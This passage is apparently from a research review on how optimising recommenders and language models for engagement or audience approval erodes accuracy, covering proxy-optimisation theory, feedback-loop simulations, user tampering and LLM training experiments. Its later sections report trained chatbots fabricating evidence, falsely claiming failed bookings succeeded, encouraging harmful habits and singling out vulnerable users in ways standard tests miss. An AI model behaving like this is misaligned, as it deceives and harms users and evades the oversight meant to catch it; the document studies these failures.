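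Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total value of 16. As the system raises the first two scores, it has to lower the others. The total rises at first, reaching 20 when all four scores are 5. But the measure the system maximises is still rising, so it continues until the first two scores are about 7.1 and the last two are zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. Someone who checked the results halfway would have concluded that the system was working well.

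The loss in this example is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from its target is at its minimum. If at least one of these attributes can fall far enough, and people find each further trade less worthwhile, total value can fall below any level. These results assume that the attributes compete for a limited resource and that the system optimises its target as far as possible. Optimising a partial goal can still help if the omitted attributes stay fixed, or if the system makes small changes, wastes nothing and targets the attributes that currently matter most.

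Adding accuracy to the targets may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to systems whose objectives include all the attributes people care about, and finds conditions under which optimising a slightly wrong version of people's values still leads to a terrible outcome.

### Impulsive and considered choices

In these models, the system pursues something other than what people want. A platform that tries to give users what they want can have a similar problem if it infers their wants from their behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, although the guest may have wanted the bowl taken away.

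In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. Each item has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive side, in which case the user moves straight on to the next item. They call p the content's "moreishness". Otherwise the considered side decides whether to stay. After each item there is a probability q that the considered side still has some use for more. While that lasts, an item is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. The averages for one session are:

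items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The considered side also decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if the expected net benefit is negative. With q = 0.8, v = 2 and W = 1, raising the moreishness has these effects:

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
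| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that maximises viewing would choose the fourth row, where sessions are twice as long as at the start and users gain nothing. If the platform instead kept p at 0 and raised q to 0.9, users would also view ten items on average, but the net benefit would be 10, so the platform could not distinguish the two cases by session length alone.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for users, it must either be more moreish (harder to stop consuming) than the best content, or last longer but give less value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do.

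The model is about whether people benefit from their time, not whether they learn the truth. *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) shows that more accurate information can leave users with less benefit. Its users are perfectly rational, can leave at any time and receive only unbiased information, but the platform controls when that information arrives. In one example, the signals that suit the user best are right 73% of the time. The platform can hold the user's attention more than three times as long by sending rarer signals that are right 92% of the time, but the user's net benefit then falls from 0.24 to 0.02. The strategy that maximises engagement leaves users no better off than if they had never visited.

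### When engagement tracks accuracy

A loss of accuracy is not inevitable in any of these models. The system drifts towards falsehood only if it can choose inaccurate messages, some of them score higher on engagement than every accurate one, and any later consequences of the error do not lower their score enough to change that. Critics can reasonably doubt that these conditions usually hold.

Engagement often reflects real value, since people generally prefer good articles to bad ones, but maximising it can still harm readers. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) shows this in a model of competing writers. Both quality and tricks such as clickbait raise engagement, but tricks take less effort and annoy readers, who ignore anything that is not worth their time. A writer who uses more tricks therefore has to offer more quality to compensate, so the two tend to appear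 together. Readers can end up worse off than if the platform had recommended acceptable articles at random, because the tricks cancel out much of the benefit of quality.

Kleinberg and colleagues give conditions under which maximising engagement is close to best for users: no content is very moreish, and every item is about equally valuable. For engagement to track accuracy, people must also be able to recognise an accurate message when they respond to it, and must care whether it is accurate. This is more likely for football scores than for claims about cancer drugs. Even a preference for truth may not be enough. *The distorting effects of producer strategies* (Stewart, Arechar and colleagues, 2024) uses a game-theoretic model to show that publishers who want to spread misinformation can induce even truth-seeking readers to engage with false stories.

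### When people punish falsehood

People may also stop trusting a source that misleads them. In the three-message example, sending C instead of A gains 20 clicks. A reader who clicks on 15% of messages would click 7.5 times over the next 50 messages, so if C drives away three of the 2,000 readers, the sender loses 22.5 clicks. Even a purely commercial sender would then do better with the accurate message.

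For this to happen, readers have to find out that C was false, hold the sender responsible and have an alternative to switch to. *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash* shows that finding out can change what people choose. In its experiment, seeing a ranking of companies by how often they advertised on misinformation websites raised the share of consumers who gave up their first-choice gift card by about eight percentage points, but shoppers do not normally see such a list.

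A platform can also keep falsehoods away from the people most likely to object. *A Model of Online Misinformation* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2024) assumes that users enjoy having their posts shared but fear being called out for spreading misinformation. In this model, a platform that maximises engagement connects everyone when an article is reliable, so that it spreads as far as possible. When an article is unreliable, the platform shows it within groups of like-minded people, who are less likely to challenge it. Political polarisation strengthens this incentive.

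Fear of criticism therefore protects accuracy only if critics see the message. The model shows what a platform that maximises engagement would gain from separating people, but it does not show that any actual ranker does so. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* points out that models of this kind represent the algorithm as an abstract policy, so they cannot be used to identify which part of a real recommender is responsible.

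### When long-run retention restores the link

A serious objection is that companies want to keep their customers. If false messages drive people away, a company could avoid them by maximising return visits instead of clicks. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports that recommenders are commonly trained on short-term engagement, but that Spotify has worked on optimising parts of its system for listening habits that develop over months.

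It is hard to connect a departure to its cause. If about 100 of the 2,000 readers leave in an ordinary month, chance would often change that number by ten, so nobody would notice the three who left because of C. A randomised test on millions of readers could detect the same rate of loss, but only if it ran long enough for them to leave. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes return visits as sparse, delayed and only partly attributable to any one recommendation, and therefore looks for early signs that a user will return. Saving an item and engaging deeply with varied content were good signs, while several shallower signals turned negative once the analysis adjusted for how much content people had seen.

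Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing session length with the number of people who visit. If sessions grow longer while fewer people come, the content is probably moreish but of little value to users. This check works only if dissatisfied people leave, but *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that people may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. In the Netflix study *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), the researchers expect higher retention to reflect greater consumer welfare but make no precise claim about welfare, because people's choices can have different causes.

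Even where retention is a good guide to satisfaction, it reflects accuracy only if mistakes eventually disappoint people. Someone who believes message C and drinks the herbal tea will probably feel better within ten days, because most colds clear up anyway. They may well credit the tea and come back for more advice.

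## Simulated feedback loops

Someone who believes that herbal tea cured their cold may come back and click on more advice about herbs. The site logs those clicks and trains on them, even though the advice it chose to show earlier helped cause them. Over many rounds of retraining, this feedback loop can make an early error permanent or slowly change what the audience wants.

Feedback loops are hard to study on a live platform because nobody can see what the same people would have done under a different system. Researchers therefore simulate users, repeatedly train a recommender on the simulated users' choices, and compare the results with those of a different recommender.

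### A good tactic that never gets a second chance

One kind of lasting error can arise without any assumptions about psychology. Suppose a health charity has sent an urgent appeal to 100,000 people, and 10% responded. It now tries a plain explanation with sources, which would draw a 12% response in the long run. The charity's software sends the explanation to 20 people and from then on uses whichever tactic has the higher response rate in the log.

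1. On average, 2.4 of the 20 people would respond. But there is an 8% chance that nobody does and a 21% chance that exactly one person does, so the chance of one response or none is 29%.
2. In that case the log puts the explanation at 0% or 5%, below the appeal's 10%.
3. The software sends everyone the appeal.
4. Every new entry in the log is about the appeal. The estimate for the explanation still rests on the same 20 people.
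5. Retraining gives the same answer next month and next year, so the software never tries the better tactic again.

The software corrects its overestimates of a tactic's response rate but not its underestimates. If a tactic with a true rate of 8% gets three responses from its first 20 people, the software adopts it and sends it to thousands more. The measured rate then falls towards 8%, and the software drops the tactic.

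The 29% covers only the first decision. Suppose the software recalculates after every message and drops the explanation as soon as its observed rate falls below 10%. Even if the software keeps the explanation after the first 20 trials, it may drop it after a later unlucky run. If the appeal's figure stays at 10%, the overall chance that the software eventually drops the better tactic is about 77%.

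Choosing at random some of the time would prevent this. If the software kept sending the explanation to one person in a hundred, chosen at random, it would have about 1,000 more trials after another 100,000 messages. The explanation's observed rate would then have about a 96% chance of being above 10%.

This lock-out can exclude a misleading tactic as easily as an accurate one. It favours tactics that did well early by chance or already had a long record, so it entrenches misleading messages mainly where an organisation was already using them.

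### Five parts of the system that a loop can change

Pagan and colleagues call this kind of loop an *ML model feedback loop* (ML is machine learning) because the system's choices determine which outcomes enter the training data. They distinguish it from four other kinds and simulate each one with 1,000 users and a single item, such as a video. The recommender predicts each user's interest from past clicks, shows the video if the prediction is above 50%, and then retrains. The users form two groups, and in most of the simulations one group starts out more interested in the video than the other.

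| Loop | What the system's choices change | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | The less keen group shrank from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | What users want or believe | Interested users became more interested, and the others less |
| Feature | What the system observes about users | An early underestimate of one group's interest disappeared |
| ML model | Which outcomes enter the training data | Predictions soon became accurate for the keener group, but much later for the other |
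| Outcome | The response itself, but not the underlying interest | Predictions settled about 0.2 away from users' true interest, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

The sampling result follows from two rules: users leave if the site does not recommend the video to them, and newcomers tend to resemble the people already there. The feature loop made the system more accurate because fresh observations replaced a biased first guess. In the ML model loop, the less interested group eventually got good predictions because random noise led the recommender to show the video to a few of its members, which worked like an accidental version of the charity's one-in-a-hundred trial.

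### Choices that grow more alike while tastes stay fixed

A feedback loop can change what people do without changing what they like. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Pagan and colleagues classify this work as an example of the feature loop, because recommendations alter the behaviour that the system observes.

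In each round, every user picks one item they have not had before. Users know almost all of an item's value to them in advance, but its position in the list also affects their choice. An item in second place has only about 57% of the pull it would have in first place. The researchers tested four ordinary recommenders, based on overall popularity, the attributes of items, the choices of friends, or patterns in everyone's past choices. They compared these with a recommender that chose at random and an ideal one that knew each user's true tastes.

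The simulation measured *homogenisation* as the overlap between each user's choices and those of the most similar other user, beyond the overlap that the ideal recommender produced. This excess overlap rose slightly and then faded when the recommenders trained only once. When they retrained in every round, it kept growing for all but the random recommender, with no matching gain in *utility*, the value that users got from their choices.

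Users who got less utility also tended to overlap more with their neighbours. Chaney and colleagues take this as a sign that homogenisation pushes some people towards poorer choices, but the correlation doesn't prove that. A recommender that represents people with unusual tastes badly could both give them poor recommendations and make them look like everyone else.

A later experiment casts more doubt on the role of the loop. Krauth and colleagues rebuilt this simulated community but made a different comparison, between two recommenders of the same type. One learned from responses to its own recommendations, while the other learned from responses to randomly chosen items and so had no feedback loop. The recommender without the loop gave users more similar recommendations. Something other than the loop therefore caused the homogenisation in this community, and the loop slightly counteracted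 it. In a second simulation, based on real film ratings, the loop did make recommendations more alike.

### Popular films become more popular

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) ran three recommenders for 20 rounds, starting from about a million real ratings that 6,040 people gave 3,706 films. In each round, each recommender trained on the ratings so far and produced a list of films for every user. Each simulated user then picked a film from the list and was more likely to pick one near the top. The researchers added an estimated rating for that film to the user's record.

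When a recommender picks films that are more popular than the average in its log, adding those picks to the log raises the average. Suppose a log of a million ratings has an average popularity score of 500, counting each film once per rating, and the recommender's picks average 1,600. Adding 100,000 picks raises the log's average to 600. If the next recommender also picks films that are more popular than the log's average, its picks will average more than 600 and raise the log's average again.

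In the simulation, the average popularity of recommended films rose for all three recommenders, and the share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's list fell. Men had supplied about three-quarters of the original ratings, so the recommendations mostly reflected films that men had rated. Over the 20 rounds, women's records moved further from their starting point than men's and came to resemble the original, mostly male average.

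Mansoury and colleagues make clear that only the record of the women's tastes changed in this experiment. The simulated users also chose films by list position alone, so a woman who disliked action films was as likely to pick one from first place as a woman who loved them. Real viewers can refuse a film, so the simulation probably exaggerates how quickly their records would drift. It still shows a real danger in reading a log as a description of what people want, because the log partly reflects what the system put first.

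### Correcting for the loop

Krauth and colleagues propose a correction, *causal adjustment for feedback loops*, that adapts inverse propensity weighting to repeated retraining. It calculates each propensity from the recommender's estimates about the user at the time. Past responses affect new recommendations only through those estimates, so adjusting for them is enough to remove the bias.

Ordinary weighting fails if a site never recommends the same film twice, because the probability of recommending a film drops to zero once the user has seen it. For rounds in which a film can't appear, the new method uses responses from rounds in which it could. This works only if a user would respond to a film the same way whenever they saw it, and if every film had some chance of appearing at some point.

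In a simulated test with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the correction reduced the average squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier correction. In the researchers' other simulations, a recommender that could learn from randomly chosen items still usually did better than the corrected one.

The method would do little for the charity, because it could only reweight the same 20 trials. Its basic form also assumes that people's tastes stay fixed. The researchers describe an extension for tastes that change over time, but the developer has to specify how they change.

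### Interests that feed on exposure

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) drop the assumption that tastes are fixed. Their model represents a user's interest in an item as an unbounded number, where 0 means a 50% chance of a click. For some items, a click raises interest by up to 0.01, and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. If interest starts at 0 and always changes by the full 0.01, it reaches 1 once the user has clicked the item 100 more times than they have ignored it, and the chance of a click is then 73%. Each further view is then more likely to raise interest than to lower it.

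The researchers call a user's interests *degenerate* if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. They prove that interest in an item that keeps appearing will grow or shrink without limit under these conditions:

- No single view can change interest by more than some fixed amount.
- Once interest is high enough, each view raises it on average by at least some minimum amount.
- Once interest is low enough, each view lowers it on average by at least some minimum amount.

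If people respond like this, even random recommendations eventually lead to extreme interests. A recommender can affect only how fast this happens, unless it stops showing the item. A site can prevent this by limiting how often each item appears to a user, but it then needs a steady supply of new items.

The researchers simulated five recommenders for 5,000 steps, each showing a user five items at a time. The user's interests became extreme fastest under a recommender that had data on which items were most self-reinforcing, and next fastest under one that had exact data on the user's current interests. The change was slower under two standard learning methods that balance trying new items against repeating successful ones, and slowest under random choice. More accurate predictions therefore made the problem worse. Exploring through random trials can slow the process, but it can also help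 a recommender find the most self-reinforcing items.

The theorem would not apply to someone who gets bored. If each click on a song lowered a listener's interest and each refusal raised it, then under the same kind of equation, interest would return to the level where the listener is equally likely to click or refuse.

### Why longer planning strengthens the incentive

In the simulations described so far, tastes or records change as a side effect, but a system that plans ahead can also gain by changing its audience. Suppose a video site can show a visitor either a cookery video or a partisan political one. The partisan video gets 0.1 fewer clicks today, but it gives the visitor a taste for politics that adds 0.01 clicks to every later visit.

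| Later visits that the system counts | Net gain from showing the partisan video |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 clicks |
| 10 | 0 |
| 100 | +0.90 clicks |

A system that maximises only today's clicks will show the cookery video, while one that maximises clicks over the next hundred visits will show the partisan one. The preference shift is the same in both cases, but it raises only the second system's score. Correcting short-term optimisation, for example by training a system to maximise clicks over months, can therefore create a new incentive to change what people want.

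In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use the term *user tampering* for a recommender's strategy of changing users' preferences to increase its reward. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for the results of its choices, often including results many steps later. They use causal diagrams to trace how a recommendation can change a user's preferences, which then affect later clicks and so the system's reward. In their simulation of a simple media site, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward from each choice, learned to make recommendations that shifted simulated users' preferences.

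They also argue that remedies for similar kinds of tampering do not work here. Stopping a recommender from responding to preferences it can change would make it of little use to users, because it would ignore what they prefer.

These results show that a learner can adopt the strategy provided that preferences respond predictably to recommendations, but not that any deployed recommender does so. Real preferences may respond too weakly or unpredictably for a system to detect the strategy's benefit among other influences on later clicks.

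### How short-sighted learners can still drift

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that the obvious remedy, making the system count only immediate responses, is harder to carry out than it sounds. They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change in a system's data caused by the system's own behaviour. They call an incentive to cause such a change *hidden* if the system would not learn to act on it, even with unlimited data.

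One test is a simple game in which a program chooses each round whether to invest. Investing loses the program half a point in that round and gains it one point in the next. A program that always invests therefore averages half a point more per round than one that never does. But a program that considers only the current round should never invest, because the benefit comes a round later.

When the researchers trained short-sighted programs individually with a basic method, the programs almost never invested. They often invested under *population-based training*, which trains many copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with altered copies of the best. By chance, some copies had invested more than others, and their earlier investments were raising their scores when selection took place. The selection step therefore copied them, although no copy had planned ahead.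 This was more likely with frequent selection and with large populations, which contained more unusual copies.

A company could produce the same effect unintentionally. Suppose it tests several short-sighted video rankers on separate groups of users and keeps whichever gets the most clicks. A ranker that happens to show each new visitor the partisan video once will get more clicks than one that shows the cookery video, as long as the test includes more than ten later visits. If the company repeated such tests every few months, it would keep selecting rankers that change their audiences in ways that increase clicks.

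Drift can occur even without this selection step. In three of five runs, a short-sighted version of Q-learning invested 80 to 90% of the time. It tended to repeat its previous choice, so the reward from one investment often arrived just as it made the next, and it could not separate the effects of the two investments.

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site. Showing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal to the site depending on how much the top article interested them. The simulation therefore combined individual and sampling loops. The recommender's objective was to predict clicks correctly, and it could do this either by modelling users more accurately or by making them more predictable.

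Population-based training raised the recommender's accuracy faster than ordinary training did. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type of user remained. The researchers built drift in users' interests into the simulation, so their finding is only that adding a selection step increased it, although the target stayed the same. The selection step had this effect only when the recommender was more than 60% accurate, and it reduced the drift below that level.

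An attempted remedy moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it would not benefit from changes it had caused. This nearly eliminated the problem in most versions of the simple tests but did not work on the simulated news site.

### Penalising preference shifts

If short-sightedness is not a reliable safeguard, developers could instead measure the shift and count it against the system. Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose doing this before a recommender goes live:

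1. Train a model on past interactions to predict how a user's preferences will change in response to a series of recommendations.
2. Use it to simulate what a new recommender would do to its users.
3. Compare the resulting preferences with a reference that the designers regard as safe. The researchers use the preferences that users had at the start and those that they would have developed under random recommendations.
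4. Train the recommender on an objective that rewards engagement but penalises departures from the safe reference.

In experiments with simulated users, recommenders trained with this penalty stayed significantly closer to the safe references than those trained without it. The researchers tested both short-sighted recommenders and ones that planned ahead, and their estimates of the shifts were accurate enough to rank the recommenders correctly.

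The true preference shifts were known only because the users were simulated. With real people, a developer sees clicks and has to infer preferences from them, which requires an assumption about how people choose. If someone clicks on more political videos, their interest in politics may have grown, or the site may have put those videos first. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can observe true preferences directly, but argue that a model that predicts behaviour well deserves some confidence. That argument is weaker if two models predict the same clicks from different preferences.

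Designers also have to decide which shifts in preferences to penalise. A person who watches a series of lectures may develop different interests and be glad of it. A penalty based on starting preferences would discourage that change as well as a harmful one. Krueger and colleagues would often prefer a system with no incentive to change preferences over one with an incentive to preserve them, since people also change their minds because of good arguments and evidence. However, their experiments show that the incentive to change preferences is difficult to remove.

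### How the results depend on the simulated users

The simulations give different results for the effects of long exposure on people, largely because they use different assumptions. Tastes never change in Chaney and colleagues' simulated community but can grow without limit in the DeepMind model. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analyse a third possibility, in which each recommendation pulls a user's preferences part of the way towards the recommended item. The pull weakens over time, because established tastes tend to be more stable than new ones. Preferences then settle within the range of what the site offers instead of growing without limit.

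In this model, the outcome depends heavily on a parameter, *a*, which sets how strongly the recommender favours the item that looks best. At *a* = 0 the recommender chooses at random, and at very high values it almost always shows the item that looks best. The researchers prove that if *a* is low enough, a user's preferences have only one possible end point, wherever they started. At high values there can be several, and early preferences help to determine which one the user reaches.

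The change can be abrupt. In an example with three items, users with three different starting preferences all ended at the same point when *a* was 7, but at different points when it was 8. An item with a predicted appeal 0.1 higher than another's is about 2.0 times as likely to appear when *a* is 7, and about 2.2 times as likely when it is 8. A small adjustment to a recommender could therefore have little visible effect at first and still lead users to quite different tastes in the long run.

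In this analysis, purely random recommendations pull everyone's preferences towards the average of all the items on offer and erase the original differences between people. This complicates the case for randomness, which would rescue the charity's better tactic and slows the drift in the DeepMind model. If real people respond this way, the preferences they would develop under random recommendations are not a neutral reference for a penalty like the one Carroll and colleagues propose.

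The items in all these simulations differ in topic, popularity or appeal, but none is true or false. Applying the results to misinformation means assuming that false items are more engaging or more self-reinforcing than true ones, which needs to be tested in experiments with real people. The lock-out result is more reliable than the others because it requires only chance and a system that stops testing what looks worse.

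Changes in taste may also be hard to notice from inside a company. In the single-user model, Lankireddy and colleagues find that once the recommender and the user's preferences settle, the recommender's estimate matches those preferences, even though it wrongly treats them as fixed. An engineer who checked its predictions at that point would find them accurate, although different early recommendations might have led the user to want something else.

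## Laboratory experiments with language models trained on audience response

Language models write their own messages, so researchers can train one on an audience's responses and then check whether its claims still match its source material. The simulated feedback loops described earlier did not allow this check, because their items had no content that could be true or false. Three recent experiments of this kind used other language models as the audience, and a fourth measured the attitudes of real people.

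### Winning a choice between two messages

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters. The models had three tasks: writing a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign statement from a candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. In each task, the instructions asked the model to stay faithful to the source. Training worked as follows:

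1. The model wrote two messages from the same source.
2. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 different characters. Each character commented on both messages, then chose which product to buy, which candidate to support or which post to like.
3. The researchers kept the message that most characters preferred and trained the model to write more like it.
4. In a second version of the experiment, they also trained the model to predict the characters' comments.

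El and Zou trained models on 1,024 sources in each task and tested them on another 1,024. In the tests, each trained model competed against its untrained version. The table shows the *excess win rate*, which is how many percentage points a model's share of the choices was above 50%. A score of +7.51 means the trained model won 57.51% of the choices. The last column compares the two training methods directly, and a positive number means adding the comments helped.

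| Task | Model | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments | Choices and comments against choices alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.08 | +0.52 | −0.10 |
| Sales | Llama | +6.26 | +5.93 | +0.48 |
| Elections | Qwen | +2.41 | +3.04 | +0.68 |
| Elections | Llama | +4.16 | +4.87 | +1.64 |
| Social media | Qwen | +5.44 | +7.51 | +3.60 |
| Social media | Llama | +2.82 | +2.43 | −0.51 |

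A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the test messages for faults. The next table shows the percentage of messages with each fault and, in brackets, the change relative to the untrained model.

| Fault | Model | Untrained | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 (+57.1%) | 1.27 (+39.6%) |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 (+5.7%) | 2.60 (+14.0%) |
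| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 (+12.5%) | 29.87 (+11.9%) |
| Elections: populist language | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 (+6.2%) | 24.97 (+8.5%) |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 (+22.3%) | 7.23 (+26.8%) |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 (+26.2%) | 6.41 (+26.2%) |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 (+5.6%) | 1.86 (+16.3%) |
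| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 (+26.5%) | 1.37 (+39.8%) |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 (+139.2%) | 4.79 (+188.6%) |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 (−14.7%) | 5.53 (−28.9%) |

The rates rose in nine of the ten rows. The exception is Llama on social media, where disinformation fell even though its posts got more likes.

The largest increase, 188.6%, is from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts, or from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Chance is very unlikely to explain that difference, but it could easily explain the rise in Llama's misleading sales pitches from about 23 to 27.

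The abstract pairs a gain with a harm in each task, but in some pairs the two figures come from different training runs. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from the Llama model trained on choices alone, whose deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% figure comes from the Llama model trained on comments as well. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populist language.

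"Disinformation" is also defined narrowly here, since GPT-4o looked only for numbers that did not appear in the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post said 80. This test misses false statements that contain no numbers, and it counts correct statistics that the model added from general knowledge as disinformation.

### Checks on the simulated choices

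El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience. Members of the first audience had short biographies, some taken from films, while members of the second were described only by age, sex, and levels of education, income and urbanisation. Populist language and misleading sales pitches again increased, by averages of 19.3% and 18.0%, but election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. The average rise in social media disinformation shrank from 71.1% to 9.2%, although the Qwen model trained on choices and comments still showed a rise of 77.4%.

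The repeat also shows roughly how noisy the rates are. The instructions to the writing model do not mention the audience, so an untrained model should perform the same in both experiments. Yet the untrained Llama's disinformation rate was 7.78% in the first experiment and 5.86% in the second, a gap nearly as large as the fall that followed training.

To test GPT-4o's judgments, the researchers labelled 20 messages by hand for each fault, ten with it and ten without. GPT-4o mostly agreed with their labels, though it missed four of the ten cases of unsafe encouragement. Ten clean messages per fault are too few to detect a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2%, and several of the rates in the table are that low.

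The only test with real people covered sales. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one written by the untrained Llama and one by the Llama trained on choices and comments, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants picked the trained model's description 520 times out of 925 (56.2%), close to its 55.9% share in the simulation. So the gain in appeal carried over to people, at least for hypothetical purchases.

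It probably had little to do with deception. At the rate in the table, 49 pitches would include only one or two misleading ones. The same is true of Qwen's posts. Training added about three posts with an invented number per hundred. Even if each had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would explain only about 3 of the 7.5 points gained, so most of the improvement must have come from other changes in the writing. In this experiment, fabrication looks more like a side effect of the training than the reason it worked.

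### Rewarding a change of belief

Fabrication was far more common in an experiment that rewarded models for changing a juror's mind. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, so claims that go beyond it are easier to identify than in an open debate.

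A Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters played the prosecutor, and a larger Qwen model played the juror. The prosecutor could see the evidence, but the juror knew only the outline of the case and what the prosecutor chose to present. After each of three rounds, the juror gave a probability of conviction. The prosecutor's reward was:

reward = final probability − starting probability + 0.1 × (score for using the required format)

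This formula does not depend on whether the defendant was guilty or whether the argument was true, although the basic instructions did tell the prosecutor to be honest.

Before reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter model raised a sceptical juror's probability from 0.1 to an average of 0.59. After 100 training steps, it raised the probability to an average of 0.96. Training increased the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 0.47 to 0.96, so both models ended close to the maximum of 1.

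Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In the case of Francis Smith, charged with murder in 1804 amid rumours of a ghost in Hammersmith, one such claim was that nobody had reported seeing a ghost that night. Models also distorted real evidence more often and tried to tell the juror what to conclude. At the end of training, almost all trials with a sceptical juror contained false information, compared with 73% of trials with a neutral one.

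The trained models also made up more claims than they had before training when they played roles outside the training: a seller inviting a buyer to view a house, and a nutritionist advising a patient.

Wei and colleagues then examined which tactics were associated with larger changes in belief. They classified the arguments in 8,800 simulated trials using a list of 42 tactics, 31 acceptable and 11 unacceptable, and adjusted for differences between cases and between instructions. Giving false information, distorting the evidence and telling the juror what to believe had some of the strongest associations with larger changes, but several acceptable tactics, including logical argument, were also associated with them. These correlations do not prove that any one tactic changed the juror's belief. They do suggest that a model could have earned a high reward honestly, although the reward did not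 favor honest tactics.

Some of the fabrications may have been mistakes. The researchers asked the models whether claims the models had invented were true facts about the case. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising the inventions. They made more errors when asked during the trial, while still playing the prosecutor, than when asked separately. A model can therefore learn to invent evidence without any sign that it keeps track of what is false.

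The juror could not look anything up, which partly explains these results. A language model may also be easier than a person to sway by simply telling it what to conclude. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated jurors may not respond as people would.

### Rewarding a thumbs-up

Ratings are closer to what chatbot companies collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already had safety training. In each round, simulated users talked to the chatbot and rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings. The next round used the newly trained chatbot, creating a feedback loop.

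The experiment had four settings:

- In the therapy setting, users described a harmful habit and gave better ratings to a chatbot that supported it. The chatbot learned to encourage the habit.
- In the booking setting, the booking software failed, but users could not see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
- In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful and gave better ratings later if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
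- In the political setting, users revealed their opinions in their questions. The chatbot learned to agree even with extreme ones.

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. Similar changes occurred in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The booking result most resembles an accuracy problem in an ordinary product. A customer who believes a flight is booked has good reason to be pleased, and the rating is logged before the mistake comes to light. The rating is a sincere response to the message, but it is no evidence that the message was true.

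At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, so they made most users independent-minded people who preferred good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and gave them that encouragement, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The background descriptions suggested that the 2% were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers replaced those hints with other differences between the groups.

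This kind of targeting is hard to find by sampling. If a chatbot misled only those 2% of users, a reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 13% chance of seeing none of theirs. Average satisfaction would not reveal the problem either, since those users gave high ratings.

Standard tests also missed the problem. The researchers gave the trained chatbots two public tests of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even for chatbots trained on users who all rewarded harm. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model. The tests did not include the kinds of users who triggered the behaviour.

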